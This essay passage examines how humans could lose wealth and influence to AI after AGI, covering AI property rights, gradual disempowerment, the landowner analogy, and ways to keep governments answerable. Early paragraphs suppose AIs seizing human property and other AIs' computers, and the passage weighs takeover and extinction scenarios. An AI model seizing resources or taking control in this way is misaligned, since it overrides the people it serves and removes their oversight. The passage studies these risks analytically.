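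Filan wondered whether AIs could avoid obsolescence through upgrades, which are probably easier to design for software than for human brains. Assadi thought people might be upgraded as well. He added that even AIs certain of remaining the strongest would have to worry about how the others would react. If the strongest AIs do 60% of the work and rob the humans, the weaker AIs that do the other 40% might strike or demand higher pay. But the strongest could also seize the weaker AIs' computers and run more copies of themselves on them. That may make conquest more tempting for AIs than for Americans conquering Alaska, who couldn't replace the Alaskans with copies of themselves.

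Filan also suggested a possible chain reaction, in which each AI has perhaps a 0.5% chance of starting to seize property and the first seizure makes others more likely. If 500 such AIs acted independently, the chance that none would start is only 8%. Assadi found this "somewhat concerning" but thought AIs might police one another to protect the system.

His reply is most convincing if many kinds of AI develop gradually and do business with people for years, so that no obvious line separates AIs from people. He compares people in that world to a man selling ice cream on a beach, who is safe from Amazon even though he couldn't understand how it works. If a single AI quickly became able to do everything by itself, it would have no other AIs to reassure. Assadi puts the chance of an explosion in AI abilities driven by software improvements alone at only 5–10%. Shulman expected AI to speed up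 its own development dramatically, which would leave much less time for AIs to become dependent on human property law.

Owners could also lose most, but not all, of their property. Assadi argues that conquerors seldom take everything, and notes that some Indian royal families kept their lands throughout British rule. But he also thinks Thomas Jefferson's plan for Native Americans made economic sense, without calling it just. The plan would have pressed them to take up modern farming and give up most of their land, perhaps 90%, in a partly forced sale. An AI could likewise conclude that it makes economic sense to press human shareholders to give up most of what they own.

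Assadi put the risk of a disaster such as human extinction or enslavement at 5–10% if AIs get property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. Even in the better case, he expects AIs to end up with most of the world's property. Under his proposal, people could own land, chips and companies, but not the AIs themselves. An AI would keep its wages unless it chose to share them with its makers or the law required it to.

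## Could people lose control of their wealth without any seizure?

People could keep every share and house they own and still lose their influence over what companies and governments do. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual disempowerment* that this could happen even if no AI plots against anyone and AI abilities never jump suddenly. Companies, governments and ordinary people would only have to keep handing tasks to AIs wherever the AIs do them better.

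Their argument begins with why institutions serve people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A culture can't last long unless the people who live by it can support themselves. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told Wiblin in a January 2026 interview that Western states have treated people well for two or three centuries "because they've needed us".

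AGI would weaken those reasons, and each loss of influence could make the others worse. Companies that sell mostly to other automated companies might lobby for laws that suit machines. Governments might use AI to shape public opinion, which would make it harder for people to organise against those laws. If the idea that AI should take over more decisions spreads widely, voters might approve of these changes. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of influence could be permanent and could end in human extinction, because keeping people alive and well takes a lot of resources.

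Duvenaud expects citizens without jobs to turn to activism, since they would have no other way to demand a larger share of what machines produce. He told Wiblin that a democracy with so many full-time activists might fall behind governments that restrict civil liberties.

People could grow rich from their shares and still have very little say in how anyone uses their property. Suppose a retired teacher owns $50,000 of shares in a company throughout the transition to AGI. Her shares might rise a hundredfold and pay good dividends, and she could still vote for the company's directors. But AIs would run the company and write the reports she reads before voting. They might also draft the laws that decide what a shareholder is entitled to.

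Kulveit has compared this kind of income to the money that His Majesty's Revenue and Customs collects in Britain. Its predecessors began collecting customs duties around the 13th century, when the king had a lot of say over the duties and could spend the proceeds. Officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but he no longer decides how the money is spent. The example illustrates how little control a title can give, but it is weak evidence that owners can lose control peacefully, because English kings lost their powers partly through a civil war, an execution and a revolution.

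### What happened to the landowners?

Beren Millidge (2025), an AI researcher, applies a similar argument to investors in *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*. He compares people after AGI to the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics, so they were very well placed to finance the new factories and railways. But within 100 to 200 years they had become a minor force, even in countries that had no revolution.

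One reason, according to Millidge, is that the valuable kind of capital changed. Factories earned far more than farmland, and most of the growth went to new firms that outsiders couldn't easily invest in. Many industrialists started with a small loan and reinvested their profits, so they needed little money from landowners. Patel similarly suggested in his June 2026 episode that the Rockefellers' heirs might be trillionaires if they had owned a slice of the whole economy, but index funds didn't exist yet.

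Landowners also didn't know how much to charge. Suppose a field earns £10 a year in rent from a farmer, and a factory on the same field would make £1,000. The landowner doesn't know how much a factory can make, and the industrialist could rent a similar field next door, so the industrialist might get the field for £15 and keep the other £985. Millidge thinks AIs could build up their own capital in the same way, by renting assets from humans who don't realize how much the AIs can earn with them.

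British history supports part of this. Some landowners profited greatly from industry. The Duke of Bridgewater opened a canal in 1761 to carry coal from his own mines, and the Grosvenor family, whose fields became some of the most expensive districts of London, is still among the richest in Britain. Owners of ordinary farmland did worse, especially from the late 1870s, when cheap grain from North America pushed down rents. By then Parliament had begun to extend the vote to people without land. It introduced a new tax on estates at death in 1894, and in 1911 it ended the House of Lords' power to permanently block most laws.

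So the decline took more than a century, and votes and taxes contributed a lot to it. Bad investments explain this less well than Kulveit's claim that economic and political losses reinforce each other. Millidge gives no figures for how much wealth the landowners kept, and his readers disagreed about it. One pointed out that the heirs of the nobility are still rich on average. Another replied that this counts only the families that kept their titles and land, out of perhaps three or four million nobles in 18th-century Europe.

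A bigger weakness of the comparison is that landowners lost their position to people with their own interests, while AIs might work for their human owners. Another of Millidge's readers imagined an industrial revolution in which aristocrats own some percentage of the capital, and the same percentage of industrialists and workers are devoted to making them richer. Those aristocrats would probably have kept their position.

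### A small share of a huge fortune

A falling share is compatible with enormous wealth. Suppose humans start with 99% of all wealth, which grows 20% a year. Other holders, such as AIs or firms that reinvest everything, start with 1%, which grows 30% a year. After *t* years, the human share is

0.99 × 1.2^*t* / (0.99 × 1.2^*t* + 0.01 × 1.3^*t*)

| Years | Human share of wealth | Human wealth compared with the start |
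|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 1 |
| 50 | 64% | 9,100 times |
| 100 | 3% | 83 million times |

Humans would lose their majority after about 57 years. By year 100, they could buy more of anything machines can make than anyone could want. But if they bid against the other holders for land, or spent against them to influence an election, they would have about $1 for every $30 the other holders had.

How easily people can keep up depends on why their wealth grows more slowly than the AIs' wealth. If everyone earns 30% a year and people spend a third of that, they can fix the problem fairly easily by spending less. Someone who starts with $1 million would have $38 million after 20 years and would be spending nearly $4 million a year. If she then held her spending at $1 million a year, her fortune would grow by about 27% the next year and by closer to 30% later on. But if AIs earn more because they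 invest better, saving more won't be enough, and she will need an AI that invests equally well for her.

Millidge argues that owners' share of wealth shrinks whenever they fail to capture all the gains from growth. If they lose 1% of their share in every round of investment, they have 37% of their original share left after 100 rounds. He thinks incumbents in today's economy probably capture less than half of new value. If owners lost half their share each round, they would have 3% of the original left after five rounds.

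In *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, Forethought researcher Tom Davidson (2025) doubts that AIs would accumulate so much. Anyone can make more copies of an AI, so competition should push AI wages down to about the cost of the computers they run on, leaving them nothing to save. People could also tax AI income at more than 50%. One of Kulveit's co-authors replied that, by the same reasoning, companies could never grow, since competition pushes their revenue down towards their costs too, yet some companies earn more than they spend and reinvest the difference. This seems right, but a company's profits belong to its shareholders. For AIs to get ahead of people, they would need to own what they earn, or to control companies so thoroughly that it no longer matters who the shareholders are.

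Physical limits would stop this kind of growth well before year 100. The Earth receives roughly 9,000 times as much energy from the sun as people now use. If energy use grew at the same rate as wealth, the economy in the example would need all that sunlight by about year 48, when humans would still own about two-thirds of everything. After that, anyone who wanted more of the Earth's land or sunlight would have to get it from another owner, and people who refused to sell could keep their share. Growth could continue in space, but Millidge expects large-scale construction there to take centuries. He also thinks people will probably live much better than they do now, even as their share shrinks.

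### Owners who never stop saving

In the June 2026 episode, Patel raised with Imas and Trammell the possibility that some owners might keep reinvesting even when they have more than they could spend. He argued that whatever firms and AIs want, the ones that grow fastest will make up more and more of the economy. He expected those to be the ones that save most and always want more computers or energy, and he thought they would have little use for human waiters.

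Trammell compared two people who start out equally rich. One eventually has all the machine-made goods he wants, while the other wants to explore the universe or expand her mind and never has enough. She will save more, so in the long run she will own most of the wealth. Since she spends it on machines, nearly all income will go to capital.

Imas agreed that this follows if someone wants wealth purely for its own sake, but he didn't think preferences usually work that way. Rich people also want others to admire them, so they buy things and build libraries. Trammell replied that a few exceptions would be enough and that such people already exist. He said they haven't taken over the economy because they die, and then their children squander the money or their foundations spend it. An owner who lived forever would avoid this, and Patel added that a trust might too, if its founder could make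 it keep accumulating.

Trammell also mentioned more ordinary motives for accumulating wealth. People who want to shape a society's politics or religion may need to outspend their opponents, which gives both sides a reason to keep accumulating. Some philanthropists might want as much wealth as possible to create more happy beings. Imas said he had no reason to expect AIs that make their own decisions to prefer dealing with humans.

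A smaller human share wouldn't necessarily be a disaster. When Patel asked Shulman in 2023 how likely an AI takeover was, his answer excluded futures in which people voluntarily decide that AIs are people too. Shulman thought a moral society of humans and AIs was a good goal, and much better than one that treats most of its intelligent beings as property forever.

### Would good advisers be enough?

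Later in the same conversation, Patel suggested that humans might end up like an endangered species. People set aside habitats for rare animals and prosecute poachers, sometimes at considerable expense, but the animals have no power. Shulman answered that conservationists don't try to give animals what they want. They don't feed hungry wild animals or find them mates. An aligned AI would try to get its human what she wants, so it would be more like a legal guardian acting for someone who can't manage alone.

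Some guardians steal from the people they are supposed to protect. Shulman thought that solving alignment would make this less of a problem, and that people would understand more than wards often do. He compared people to a president who has the final say over science policy without understanding most of the science. Good advisers can explain the choices and carry out the president's decision.

Patel wondered whether advising people would be more like explaining a negotiation to a chimpanzee, with humans as a "protected child" at best. Shulman disagreed, arguing that people can understand almost everything they care about. They can't follow every line of a government's software, for example, but they can understand that one version costs more and is less likely to lose data. They can also say whether they want humanity to survive, or how crowded and happy they want a future society to be.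 He concluded that honest advisers could help them get a future they like in those respects.

This is a good answer to the chimpanzee comparison, because a chimpanzee can't understand a summary. It works less well if owners who stop to think fall behind their competitors. Suppose a project has 100 steps and each takes an AI an hour. Without human approval, it takes about four days. If the owner takes a day to approve each step, it takes 104 days, and a rival who never asks for approval could finish 25 such projects in that time. If she approves only the goal and the final plan, it takes about six days. She can keep control of her aims with a modest delay, provided she lets the AI handle the details.

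Competition is more dangerous when it rewards people for gambling with those aims. One defender of the gradual disempowerment argument imagines an obedient AI that offers to build its owner a more useful successor with only a 90% chance of being aligned. If she accepts ten such offers, the chance that every successor is aligned falls to about 35%. An honest AI would tell her this and she could refuse, but it couldn't stop her rivals from accepting, and they might then overtake her.

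Davidson thinks governments and company leaders could agree to stop such a race, especially if truthful AIs warned them where it was heading. He finds gradual disempowerment convincing mainly when AIs are misaligned or when a few people gain power over everyone else. Otherwise, people could have AIs invest for them, much as venture capitalists do now, and change course if they saw themselves losing influence. A reader of *Gradual disempowerment* also thought a takeover by some humans or misaligned AIs was more likely than everyone losing power.

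One of Kulveit's co-authors answered that leaders might see the danger and still fail to agree, because they would have to bargain over who gets what. Some might knowingly accept a century of wealth and power in return for letting their AIs take over afterwards. Davidson replied that this still involves misalignment, since an aligned AI would keep representing its owner's interests after the handover. He seems right about the owner in that example, but his reply doesn't cover people whose leaders made the bargain without them.

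Kulveit replied to Davidson by asking whom a government's AIs would be aligned with. If they serve the president personally, the country becomes a dictatorship. If they serve the state as an institution, officials may end up approving whatever the AIs propose. Davidson asked why those officials wouldn't notice and change the AIs' goals, or why AIs loyal to the state wouldn't pursue its official purpose of protecting its people. The answer probably depends on how much the officials still understand by then, and on whether anyone else can check what the AIs are doing.

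Davidson and Kulveit also disagreed about whether people will keep control of culture. Davidson expects them to, as long as they have much more money than AIs. Kulveit pointed out that people in India and Pakistan, often with very little money, already influence right-wing debate on American Twitter through anonymous accounts. Davidson answered that humans will own the AIs that produce culture. But many of those owners will be shareholders in companies that compete for attention, and that competition already produces plenty of clickbait that people don't particularly want.

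A 2026 critique, *Why do we need social singularity?*, questions the assumption in gradual scenarios that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose power. In the growth example, humans still own 93% of all wealth after 25 years, so a long pause at that point would leave them with plenty of resources to change the rules.

### Keeping governments answerable

Shulman's first proposal in his second 2024 interview with Wiblin was AI advice that political opponents could both trust. People have good reason to distrust an AI that recommends a regulation favouring its maker. Shulman suggested that each party could train its own AI to predict events accurately, then examine its inner workings to find out what it actually predicts. If AIs built by rival parties gave the same answer, voters could take it seriously without understanding how the AIs work. He compared this to scientists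 of different religions agreeing about when the dinosaurs lived.

Such AIs could also check every major government decision, which human journalists don't have time to do. Shulman thought elections could change enormously if even 5% of voters asked a trusted AI which party would leave them better off and voted accordingly. Officials would find it harder to ignore good advice that everyone could see. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention prevented others from testing while its own test was delayed. An adviser the president trusted could have explained the harm the delay would cause, including lost votes.

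Shulman told Wiblin his best guess was that AI would greatly improve public understanding, but he saw ways it could go wrong. People like news that flatters their side, and some might ask an AI to protect their beliefs from contrary evidence. A dictatorship could train AIs to make its officials more loyal, and its future leaders might then believe their own propaganda.

Duvenaud doubts that citizens will get the best advisers. In his interview with Wiblin, he expected governments to keep the most capable AIs for themselves, because a civilian with a strong enough AI could organise a coup or an effective protest. Another supporter of the argument imagines a government-approved AI telling a user that the country does need massive reform, but that the law forbids it to advise on how to bring this about.

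Good advice also won't help much if the government can override it by force. Shulman told Wiblin that automated police and soldiers trained to refuse illegal orders would also have to resist illegal reprogramming. Otherwise, a president whose robots refused to join a coup could retrain them. He wanted rival parties to audit these AIs together and a large majority to approve their motives. His model was the US Federal Election Commission, which includes members of both parties.

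Courts would need to rule on violations much faster, and countries might need to hold elections more often. If the economy doubled every year, it would grow 16-fold during a four-year term. Wiblin pointed out that changing the American election schedule would probably take a constitutional amendment, while Britain's Parliament could call elections more easily. Shulman admitted that reforms like these would need a lot of foresight and meet great resistance.

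Trammell expects rules that reserve political decisions for humans to be temporary. He told Patel that countries run by AIs would probably outcompete the others once AIs became much better at governing. A country could keep human voters in charge of its goals and let AIs do the rest, but its rivals might still gain by dropping the voters. Requiring a large majority to approve the AIs' motives would make those motives harder to corrupt, but under a two-thirds rule, 34% of the legislature could block a change even after everyone else had realised that the original motives were a mistake.
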